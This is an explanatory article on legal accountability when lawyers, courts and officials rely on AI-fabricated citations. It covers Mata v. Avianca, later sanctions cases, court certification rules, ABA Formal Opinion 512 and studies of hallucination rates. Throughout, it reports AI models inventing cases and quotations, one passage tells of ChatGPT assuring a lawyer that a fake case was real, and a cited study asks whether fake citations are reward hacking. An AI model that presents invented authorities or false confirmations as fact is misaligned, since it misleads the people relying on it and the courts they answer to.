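# Accountability when police, courts and officials act on fabricated AI output

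## How AI invents sources and who is expected to notice

Since 2023, lawyers, judges, prosecutors, police officers and civil servants have signed or acted on documents containing material that an AI system made up. The best-known examples are legal briefs citing decisions that no court issued, but AI systems have also made up quotations, scholarly references and descriptions of events. The software is usually a large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT. Its inventions are called hallucinations, meaning output that reads as fact but is false or has no source, and that nobody intended. A hallucination can do damage in a court or government office only if several people, some of them professionally obliged to check, let it through.

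### How a language model produces a citation

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, and it builds its answers piece by piece from those predictions. According to *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, nothing in the training text is labeled true or false. The program learns regular patterns, such as spelling, but does badly with arbitrary facts that appear only once or twice. OpenAI compares this to training software on pet photographs. The software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

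A legal citation is part pattern and part birthday. American ones have a strict form: the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model reproduces that form without trouble. Which case begins on which page is arbitrary. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had ChatGPT models draft legal documents and then looked up the cases cited. One of their examples of a hallucination is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It looks right down to the pages the reader should turn to. The decision printed at that place is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

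The research paper behind OpenAI's post, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turns the birthday intuition into a theorem. Take any model fresh from its first stage of training and use it as a sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a set probability, and as false otherwise. Test the sorter on a mixture, half true statements and half random errors. Then

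$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the mixture that the sorter gets wrong. The fraction is the number of possible true statements divided by the number of possible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small at this stage. A person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny, and a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Much the same presumably applies to obscure appeal rulings.

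Hallucination is still avoidable, because a model can answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models do so too rarely because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, which rewards guessing. OpenAI reports that on one factual quiz, an older model declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A newer model declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, so it would rank below the older one if only right answers counted.

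Asking a model for sources can make it fabricate more of them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to a set of freely downloadable models, with and without a request for citations. Some were raw text predictors, and others had gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor into an assistant. The request sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models and reduced it in the three original raw ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Naboulsi says post-training may reward answers that look sourced, since few evaluators check, but considers this unproven because simply obeying the instruction would produce the same result. The risk to lawyers is much the same under either explanation, because they routinely ask for citations.

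Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how this failure arises inside one of its Claude models. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to reply that it has too little information, and a familiar name switches the circuit off. When researchers interfered with the circuit, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess. The circuit can also misfire without interference, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The name of a much-litigated company might have the same effect on a request for cases, though Anthropic's examples concern people.

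### Tools that search first

Legal publishers sell tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches documents that seem relevant from a database and a language model then writes an answer with them as input. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that the technique reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the LexisNexis tool returned a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and a plaintiff called William Luther, and the model then built on the user's false premise instead of rejecting it.

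Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found high hallucination rates on hand-written questions that contained a wrong assumption about the law. People without lawyers are likely to ask such questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that the most worrying and probably most likely outcome is that a model bases its answer on a lay user's mistaken idea of the law.

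Newer "deep research" tools search many times and pass results between several model instances, so errors can enter at more points. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced faults through three such systems. In the two with stronger models, most hallucinations arose in the early stages, and most wrong citations arose at the stage that assembles the report. *DRNOISE* (2026) found in tests that a single plausible but false document could overturn a conclusion that the tool had previously got right. These tools also return web addresses that never existed, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) conjectures that a model trained with search may keep citing when search is off, making up the references it would otherwise have fetched.

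### Four kinds of false output

A *fabricated authority* is a decision, statute or publication that does not exist. In a Nevada federal case, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist, according to Liu and colleagues. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a set of tests for legal AI, includes a clearer example, Article 1300 of a civil code that ends at Article 1260.

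A *false quotation* attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. A plaintiff suing the games company Take-Two attributed a line about courts' power "to police themselves" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain the line.

A *misrepresented authority* is a real source cited for something it does not say. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, imagine a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks an AI tool whether they have 30 days to appeal. The tool says yes and cites a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

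An *invented fact* is a false statement about events or people rather than the law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that when a lawyer has a model redraft a document, the model may change a contract sum or swap the plaintiff and defendant without flagging the change.

Looking up a fabricated authority usually exposes it, although a failed search is not proof, because free databases lack some genuine cases. Looking up a misrepresented authority tends to reassure the checker, because the link opens, the names match and the topic is right. Finding the error requires reading the source and knowing enough law to see that it does not apply, which is why Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright fabrication. Invented facts are also hard to check because there is no index of events to search. Someone has to compare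 the text with the earlier draft, the contract or the recording, or ask a person who was there.

Errors in partly true output are also easy to miss in a quick check. In the tests reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to give a paper's first author correctly but invent the co-authors. Different kinds of error can also appear together. One brief in the Lindell litigation, described in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), had nearly thirty defective citations, including invented cases, misquotations and rulings credited to the wrong source.

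### Unknowing, reckless, deliberate

Some people who file false citations do not know that a chatbot can invent cases, and judges have accepted that this is often true of self-represented litigants. Others know the output may be false but file it unchecked, which is recklessness. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports on an Alabama lawyer who learned that a filing cited a made-up precedent and promised not to repeat the mistake. The lawyer then cited, in a justice's words, "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". An ignorant filing and a reckless one look the same on paper, so earlier warnings are important evidence of what the filer knew.

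Forging evidence with AI is different from hallucination. Someone who generates a photograph of an injury that never happened and submits it as evidence knows that it is false, and the program has done what its user asked. An innocent error can still turn into deliberate deceit. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made AI-invented citations famous in 2023, tried to hide how they had come by theirs.

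### Automation bias

Automation bias partly explains why trained professionals accept such output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong it can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

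Chatbots may be worse in this respect than older machines. A human adviser hesitates or admits that a question is outside their field, whereas AI advice "carries few markers of doubt", the psychologist Steven Shaw writes in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments in which 1,372 participants solved reasoning problems with or without a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the unaided level when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. Using the chatbot made people more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it.

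None of these people were checking a legal brief, so the percentages don't apply to lawyers who are. Those lawyers do face the same conditions, some of them in a worse form. In another experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort. Reading a cited judgment takes a lot of extra effort, and a lawyer who skips it gets no feedback until someone else finds the error.

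### One citation, six people

If the *Grand Jury Subpoenas* citation had gone into a real brief, the toolmaker could have caught it earlier by having the software look up every citation before displaying it. But toolmakers expect lawyers to check. Warren (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters, says attorneys have a duty to check all facts and citations before filing. Yet lawyers have also read advertising such as LexisNexis's 2024 promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations."

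A junior lawyer typed the prompt and could have found *National Gypsum* in a minute with a database subscription. But the tool appeared to have done the research, and a senior colleague was going to read the draft. Caution also wears off. A teacher writing in LSJ, an Australian law journal, saw students who had been trained on AI errors start out wary, then stop checking as accurate details accumulated. The teacher called this "verification drift".

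The next person expected to notice is the signer, who vouches for the document whoever or whatever drafted it. The signer can ask for a copy of every case cited, but may assume that the junior has read them. Lawyers who miss fabricated cases at this stage often plead lack of time. A supervising partner can ask whether anyone used AI and how they checked its output. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify all AI output and to keep their supervisory responsibilities, as summarised in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). But a partner who sees only a polished brief signed by a colleague has little reason to check it.

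The opponent has the best motive to check a filing's citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. But checking costs the opponent's client money, and lawyers usually read the other side's brief for weak arguments, assuming the cases exist. The judge and clerks can look up anything, but may take the opponent's silence as a sign that the citations are sound. Courts have said that opponents, clerks and judges are badly placed to do the checking that a filer skipped.

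Much of what goes wrong along this chain comes from misplaced trust in the next person rather than automation bias, which is misplaced trust in a machine. These failures would happen even if everybody distrusted the software. The chain can also be much shorter. A self-represented litigant both prompts the AI and signs the filing, with no supervisor. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) mentions a Turkish case in which an enforcement office preferred a chatbot's rent calculation to undisputed documents, so the decision-maker itself introduced the error.

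### Three senses of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for the false citation can mean that they caused it, had a duty to catch it, or are punished for it. The causes include the junior lawyer's prompt, the program that generated the citation and the maker's design choices. The duty to verify is a legal or professional obligation to check a statement before submitting it or acting on it. This duty falls most clearly on the signer, who may never have used the chatbot. Punishment can be a sanction, which is a court-imposed penalty such as a fine or removal from the case, or a referral to the profession's disciplinary body. It may fall on the signer, on several people or on nobody.

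A program that causes an error cannot owe a duty or pay a fine, but its maker can. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that AI falsehoods are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, and that this changes the analysis of liability. The same reasoning applies to lawyers, who by now could foresee the risk too. The client did not cause the error, had no duty to check for it and faces no penalty, but still loses if the court dismisses the appeal.

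## 2023–2024: the first sanctioned lawyers and the first rules

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The false citations later filed in *Mata v. Avianca* were among the first to reach a judge, but *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's running database of court decisions, lists four incidents from the preceding ten weeks. In one of them, an appeal in Western Australia, a self-represented litigant cited fictitious authorities, and the court could only guess that a chatbot had supplied them. In *Mata*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of New York questioned the lawyers under oath and on June 22, 2023 published an account, with dates, of what each had done.

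### From prompt to filing

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts. When Avianca moved the case to a federal court where Schwartz was not admitted, Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, became the lawyer of record. Schwartz kept doing all the substantive work, so LoDuca was signing papers that Schwartz wrote.

In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss Mata's claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He had heard about it from the press and relatives and thought it was a "super search engine".

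His first prompt told the program to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The reply was general, concluded that it had, and cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". That fits Naboulsi's later finding that asking assistant models for citations makes them fabricate more.

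Schwartz never had the full text of any of these decisions and quoted from ChatGPT's excerpts. LoDuca read the draft for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases. He signed it, declared under penalty of perjury that it was true, and filed it on March 1.

### Ten weeks of standing by the cases

On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and testified that he had assumed the missing decisions were unpublished or hard to get.

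Castel searched too, failed to find several of the cases, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written and brought to his office. Attached were what purported to be eight of the nine decisions, some only as excerpts. ChatGPT had generated six of the eight.

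The fabricated opinions did not read like judgments. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" begins as a claim over George Varghese's death but becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who was denied a seat because of overbooking. The plaintiff's bankruptcy changes from one type to another, and the text stops without a conclusion. "Petersen v. Iran Air" cites itself as precedent. Judge Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" "gibberish" and held that reading even its opening passages would have alerted LoDuca to the problem.

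On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not sanction him. Schwartz did not admit until May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. He said he had used the program to "supplement" his research, but his only other research was confirming two real cases elsewhere. He also attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real and got the answer that it was, suggesting that the program's output had misled him before he filed. But twelve days later he said he had asked after the May 4 order, when he already suspected that the case was fake.

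### What the $5,000 was for

Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the six invented opinions. He did not require an apology, writing that "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

The main legal basis for the sanctions was Rule 11 of the federal civil rules. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs, files or submits a paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this only to the best of their knowledge, but they must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Since 1993 the duty has also covered "later advocating" the paper, so a lawyer who leaves a false statement uncorrected while the motion is pending can violate the rule even if they filed it innocently. A firm normally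 shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, which is why the Levidow firm shared the penalty.

The rules for sanctions depend on who starts the proceeding. If an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the filer gets 21 days to withdraw the paper, and after that a judge may punish conduct that was merely unreasonable. When a judge acts on his own initiative, as Castel did, federal courts in New York require subjective bad faith, which sloppy research does not establish. Lying and conscious avoidance both qualify as bad faith. Conscious avoidance means being aware that something is very probably true and choosing not to confirm it.

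Castel based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz almost entirely on what Schwartz did after Avianca exposed the error. In April, Schwartz failed to tell the court that he had looked for "Varghese" and could not find it, and his explanations in May and June misled the court. His testimony left unclear whether that search also came before the first filing. One of the three grounds against LoDuca arose earlier, on March 1, when he signed the first filing without any inquiry, knowing that Schwartz was unfamiliar with the law involved. The other two were the April affidavit and his lie about the vacation.

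Castel wrote that if the lawyers had come clean in March or April, the record "would look quite different". He did not say they would have gone unpunished, or how much of the $5,000 penalty was for the error and how much for the concealment. But on his reasoning, a prompt admission would probably have spared Schwartz a sanction, while LoDuca would still have had to answer for signing without checking.

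Castel rested the penalty, in the alternative, on the court's inherent power to punish abuse of its own process, which also requires bad faith. Professional rules, which disciplinary bodies enforce, are a third source of duties. New York's Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who does not know that a case is fake does not break this rule, but does so by leaving the citation uncorrected after somebody points it out. Castel cited Rule 3.3 but did not rely on the separate duties of competence, which covers understanding one's tools, and supervision, which makes senior lawyers answer for those under them.

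In a separate ruling that day, Castel dismissed Mata's claim as too late. He had attached "Varghese", one of the invented cases, to his sanctions opinion, watermarked as not to be cited. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included its text and added links to the fake cases cited in it. Within days they had replaced the text with an image.

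### What the next decisions added

By the end of January 2024, the law professor Eugene Volokh had seen 13 cases of AI-invented citations in a year, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*. The thirteenth was *Park v. Kim* (2024), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York.

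The lawyer, Jae Lee, had filed a reply brief that cited two court decisions, one of which did not exist. When asked for a copy of it, Lee said she could not provide one. She had searched at length for a case to support a point she thought uncontroversial, found nothing, and asked ChatGPT, which had earlier helped her find a key for antique furniture. Her client lost the appeal for an unrelated reason, having repeatedly defied orders to hand over evidence.

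Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" had left room for argument about how much checking was enough. The appeals judges set a minimum by requiring lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, which would confirm that those authorities exist. The judges also showed that a court can act without proving a cover-up. They imposed no fine and made no finding of bad faith, but they referred Lee to the court's Grievance Panel, which investigates lawyers' conduct, and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling, in Korean if necessary. In November 2025 a judge in the Southern District of New York still cited *Park* in a practice rule requiring filers to verify every source.

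*Zhang v. Chen*, decided in British Columbia in February 2024, dealt with who should pay for the work of exposing fake citations. Global News' *Court hits B.C. lawyer with costs over fake AI-generated cases* (2024) described it as probably Canada's first such case. Chong Ke, who represented a father who wanted his children to visit him in China, cited two decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The mother's lawyers could not find them and repeatedly asked for copies. CTV News' *A B.C. lawyer submitted 'fictitious' cases generated by ChatGPT to the court* recounts that they also hired a researcher, who concluded that the decisions did not exist. Ke wrote an email admitting the mistake for a colleague to hand over at the hearing, but the hearing did not go ahead that day and the email stayed with the colleague.

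The mother's side asked for special costs, an award against a lawyer personally that requires reprehensible conduct or an abuse of process. Justice David Masuhara called citing fake cases an abuse of process but refused the award. Thiele (2024), in *Lawyer ordered to pay costs for citing fake cases in court material*, reports that he refused because Ke had withdrawn the cases before the hearing, and because the other side had the resources to expose them and would have done so in time. Masuhara also accepted that Ke had not meant to deceive anyone. He still made Ke personally pay two days' worth of hearing costs, under an ordinary costs rule that does not require such misconduct.

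Ke therefore had to pay for an honest mistake, where an American lawyer might not have. In *Mata* the opponent had not asked for its expenses, and Castel ordered no payment to it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026) records that Masuhara also gave Ke 30 days to review all her files before the court for AI-generated citations. The Times Colonist's *BC Law Society investigates lawyer who used AI* reports that the provincial law society opened an investigation. The father lost the application, but not because of the fabricated cases, which nobody had argued.

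Courts in this period did not consistently order lawyers to pay more than self-represented litigants. Thiele contrasts a self-represented litigant in Missouri, who had to pay $10,000 in costs after citing 24 cases, 22 of them fictitious, with a Massachusetts lawyer, who had to pay $2,000 after relying on fictitious cases in three memoranda. Courts began imposing heavier penalties on lawyers in 2025.

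### Judges start asking for certificates

Some judges set rules on AI use before Castel ruled. On May 30, 2023, five days after Schwartz's admission, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring everyone who appeared before him to file a certificate. It had to state either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a human would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. A week later, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered filers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation.

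Whole courts then adopted their own rules, which differed widely. The Second Circuit quoted two of them in footnotes to *Park*. The federal court for eastern Texas allowed the technology, cautioned lawyers that it may produce false content and reminded them that they must verify it. The federal court for eastern Missouri, on its page for self-represented litigants, banned the use of generative AI in drafting. The Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association's *Second Circuit Indicates That Rule 11 Covers Relying on Generative AI* lists general orders from several more courts, including those in Hawaii and New Jersey. A lawyer with cases in several courts could face a ban in one, a duty to disclose AI use in another and no rule in a third.

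In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that all generated text "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human." Bloomberg Law said it would have been the first such rule at a federal appeals court. The Fifth Circuit (2024) published the comments it received, which are the fullest record of the debate at the time.

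### Did lawyers need a new rule?

Most of the objectors thought the duty already existed. Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, pointed out that pasting unread text from somebody else's brief was wrong long before AI, and that nobody had written a rule about it. Joshua Cottle, in San Antonio, argued that Rule 11 already covered this, and appended a version of the argument written by ChatGPT. Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer, brought up a 1972 Supreme Court case that described a prisoner who made up authorities such as "Aesop v. Fables" and "Dogood v. The Planet Earth", which other prisoners then cited.

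Elefant's practical objection seems stronger than her historical one. She had prepared her comment with an ordinary legal database and could not tell whether its search function used generative AI, so she would not have known which box to tick. Andrew Gould, an appellate lawyer in Houston, worried that judges would read a brief more sceptically if its author disclosed using AI. Shelby Shanks, also in Houston, expected side disputes over who had used what.

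Other critics thought the proposal too weak. Gary Sasso, head of the Florida firm Carlton Fields, called it "almost worse than no policy at all". He argued that a junior lawyer could confirm that every case in an AI-written brief existed and still miss contrary rulings that a researcher would have found. Alan Goldstein, in California, objected to the words "a human" and wanted the checking done by an attorney or someone an attorney directly supervised. To avoid having to define AI, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas and the scholar Maura Grossman proposed that every filer certify that someone had checked all citations and legal analysis, whatever tool had produced them. But filers would not learn from such a certificate that chatbots invent cases, and a person who trusted ChatGPT might sign it in good faith.

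The two sides largely agreed on what lawyers had to do but disagreed about whether lawyers knew it. The early cases support those who wanted a warning. Lee filed her brief in an appeal from a New York court eleven weeks after the *Mata* ruling, which the legal press had covered widely. Ke had missed her law society's notices about AI. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, had also supplied fake citations and said that he took Google's Bard for a "super charged search engine", nearly the same phrase Schwartz had used. Every filer sees a certificate at the time of filing but may never see a notice on a website.

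LoDuca's conduct is the best argument against requiring lawyers to sign a certificate about AI use. He signed under penalty of perjury without having read any of the cases, and someone who does that will probably sign a second certificate just as readily. At most, a question about AI might have prompted him to ask Schwartz where the cases came from.

Later cases in Canada suggest that specific rules do more to remove excuses than to prevent errors. Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration of AI-generated content since December 2023. The American College of Trial Lawyers describes a 2025 immigration case in which a lawyer filed non-existent cases without a declaration, and the judge, who had no evidence that AI was the cause, imposed no sanction. The same year, Alberta's appeal court, whose notice on AI dated from October 2023, warned that people who ignored such "clear and unambiguous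 requirements" should not expect leniency.

In *Park*, the Second Circuit held that "a licensed attorney" needs no special rule to know that filings must be accurate. That reasoning does not apply to people without a licence. Rule 11 binds them, but they may never have heard of it, and LIANS's *Self Represented Litigants Using AI* adds that nobody can discipline a lay person and that a costs award against one may be hard to collect. The case for a plain warning is considerably stronger for them than for lawyers.

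On June 10, 2024, the Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal after objections from many attorneys, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). The court's notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, left the existing duty to check filings in place and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense." Grossman and the retired federal judge Paul Grimm told Law360, in *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, that they hoped other courts would follow. The Fifth Circuit acted on its warning in 2026, when it disciplined a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a case about invented citations, while still having no AI rule. Other courts, including Florida's Supreme Court, returned to certification that year.

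### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association, the country's main voluntary association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion applies the association's Model Rules, on which most states base their own, to generative AI. It creates no new duty, and no court or disciplinary body has to follow its advice.

The opinion explains the duties of competence and supervision, which *Mata* did not focus on. Competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, to keep that understanding current as the tools change, and to check the output independently to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program's summaries on a sample of contracts and found them accurate need not reread every contract. For court filings, however, lawyers must review the citations and the analysis before submitting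 them, and correct any errors. Under the duty of supervision, managers must set clear policies on AI and train their staff.

The opinion also covers confidentiality and billing, which the sanctions cases had barely touched. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent prompting the tool and checking its output, but not for the hours the tool saved.

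## How often the tools err and how many court cases are known

Under Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, so it helps to know how often a tool is wrong. Published error rates run from about 1% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers gave the models different tasks and counted errors differently.

### Error rates in experiments

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, reported that general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). One of Dahl's tasks gave a model only a case's citation and year and asked for the main holding, the point of law the court decided. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 answers to that task by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct. The 58% figure is now mostly of historical interest because the models are long out of date and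 few lawyers would ask a chatbot for a holding this way.

Magesh and colleagues tested tools built for lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their method in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. In the version published in 2025, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. That figure includes answers that cited a real case that did not support them, as in the Judge Wilgarten example, so it does not measure invented cases alone. The tests date from 2024, and the publishers have since released newer products.

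Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests, modelled on filings that courts had flagged, to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or the name and the page reference belonged to different cases. Around 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

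A rate per citation understates the risk per document. Eight models answering 92 requests with some 8,000 citations works out at about eleven citations per document. If each citation has the same chance p of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false citation among eleven is

$$1-(1-p)^{11}$$

That comes to 13% at the GPT-4o rate and 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. Still, a lawyer who kept filing GPT-5.1's drafts unread would soon be caught. Newer models also cite more cases per document than older ones, so the risk per document can grow even if the rate per citation holds steady. They also cite lesser-known cases, which may make for better arguments but take longer to check. Other rulings had cited the median case used by the GPT-3.5 models more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for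 one of the GPT-4o models.

GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the evidence on later models is mixed. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over time. The newest models almost never cited works that do not exist, but three other weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. When someone asks a legal question based on a mistaken idea of the law, newer models could therefore invent fewer cases but misrepresent more real ones to support the mistake.

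Demir tested something close to this on models available in October 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cited an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding blanked out. The model had to choose among five real holdings or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had swapped the right holding for a similarly worded one from another case, so "none" was correct. Gemini chose a wrong holding in 38% of those questions, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude Haiku in 81%. When one passage described a court declining to introduce a remedy that looked better in hindsight, all six text-generating models picked the same wrong holding, which also discussed remedies.

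When the right holding was on the list, those models wrongly answered "none" less than 8% of the time. They lean heavily towards giving an answer, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The most cautious system Demir tried, which returns probabilities instead of text, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered questions but also rejected 26% of the right holdings.

Demir tested small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings, with nothing to search. A top model with a legal database would probably do better, so the results are a poor guide to how often a lawyer's research tool fails in late 2026. They do show that a model that no longer invents cases can still misuse real ones.

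### Charlotin's database

Experiments measure a model's output, much of which never reaches a judge. The main record of hallucinations that do is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin started it in April 2025, when he was discussing the limits of language models in law and noticed how little data there was on hallucinations. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them.

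The database counts rulings, not filings or false citations. A ruling qualifies if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin includes some rulings in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, and calls this a judgment call. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

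A database entry is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were flagged for a professional sanction. The AI tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of them. In one of the "Implied" cases, from New York, the lawyer blamed viruses and malware on his computer.

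Charlotin sometimes reports hallucinations that the court did not establish. In a Kansas case against the city of Topeka, the judge did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained any, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two. He offers visitors demonstrations of that software, so he has some commercial interest in the problem. He is nevertheless less alarmed by it than many people who cite him.

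The total has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 rulings in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total was 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,203 on October 19, when Demir counted 1,264 from 2026 alone. Robert gives a total of 2,334 for November 23.

A running total can only go up, so quarterly figures are a better measure of whether the problem is getting worse. In 2026 they fell from 462 rulings in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

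Delay in finding cases probably explains some of that fall. The four quarters add up to 1,390 rulings, which leaves 944 from before 2026. Since the database held about 712 at the end of December, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older rulings after that. Such additions seem to arrive within months, because the count of American lawyer entries for 2025 barely changed between July and October. If so, the first quarter of 2026 is close to complete and the third is not. Finding 25% more rulings from the third quarter would bring it to 470, slightly above the first. The decline may be real, but it is too early to be confident. Even so, 2026 has already produced more rulings than all earlier years together.

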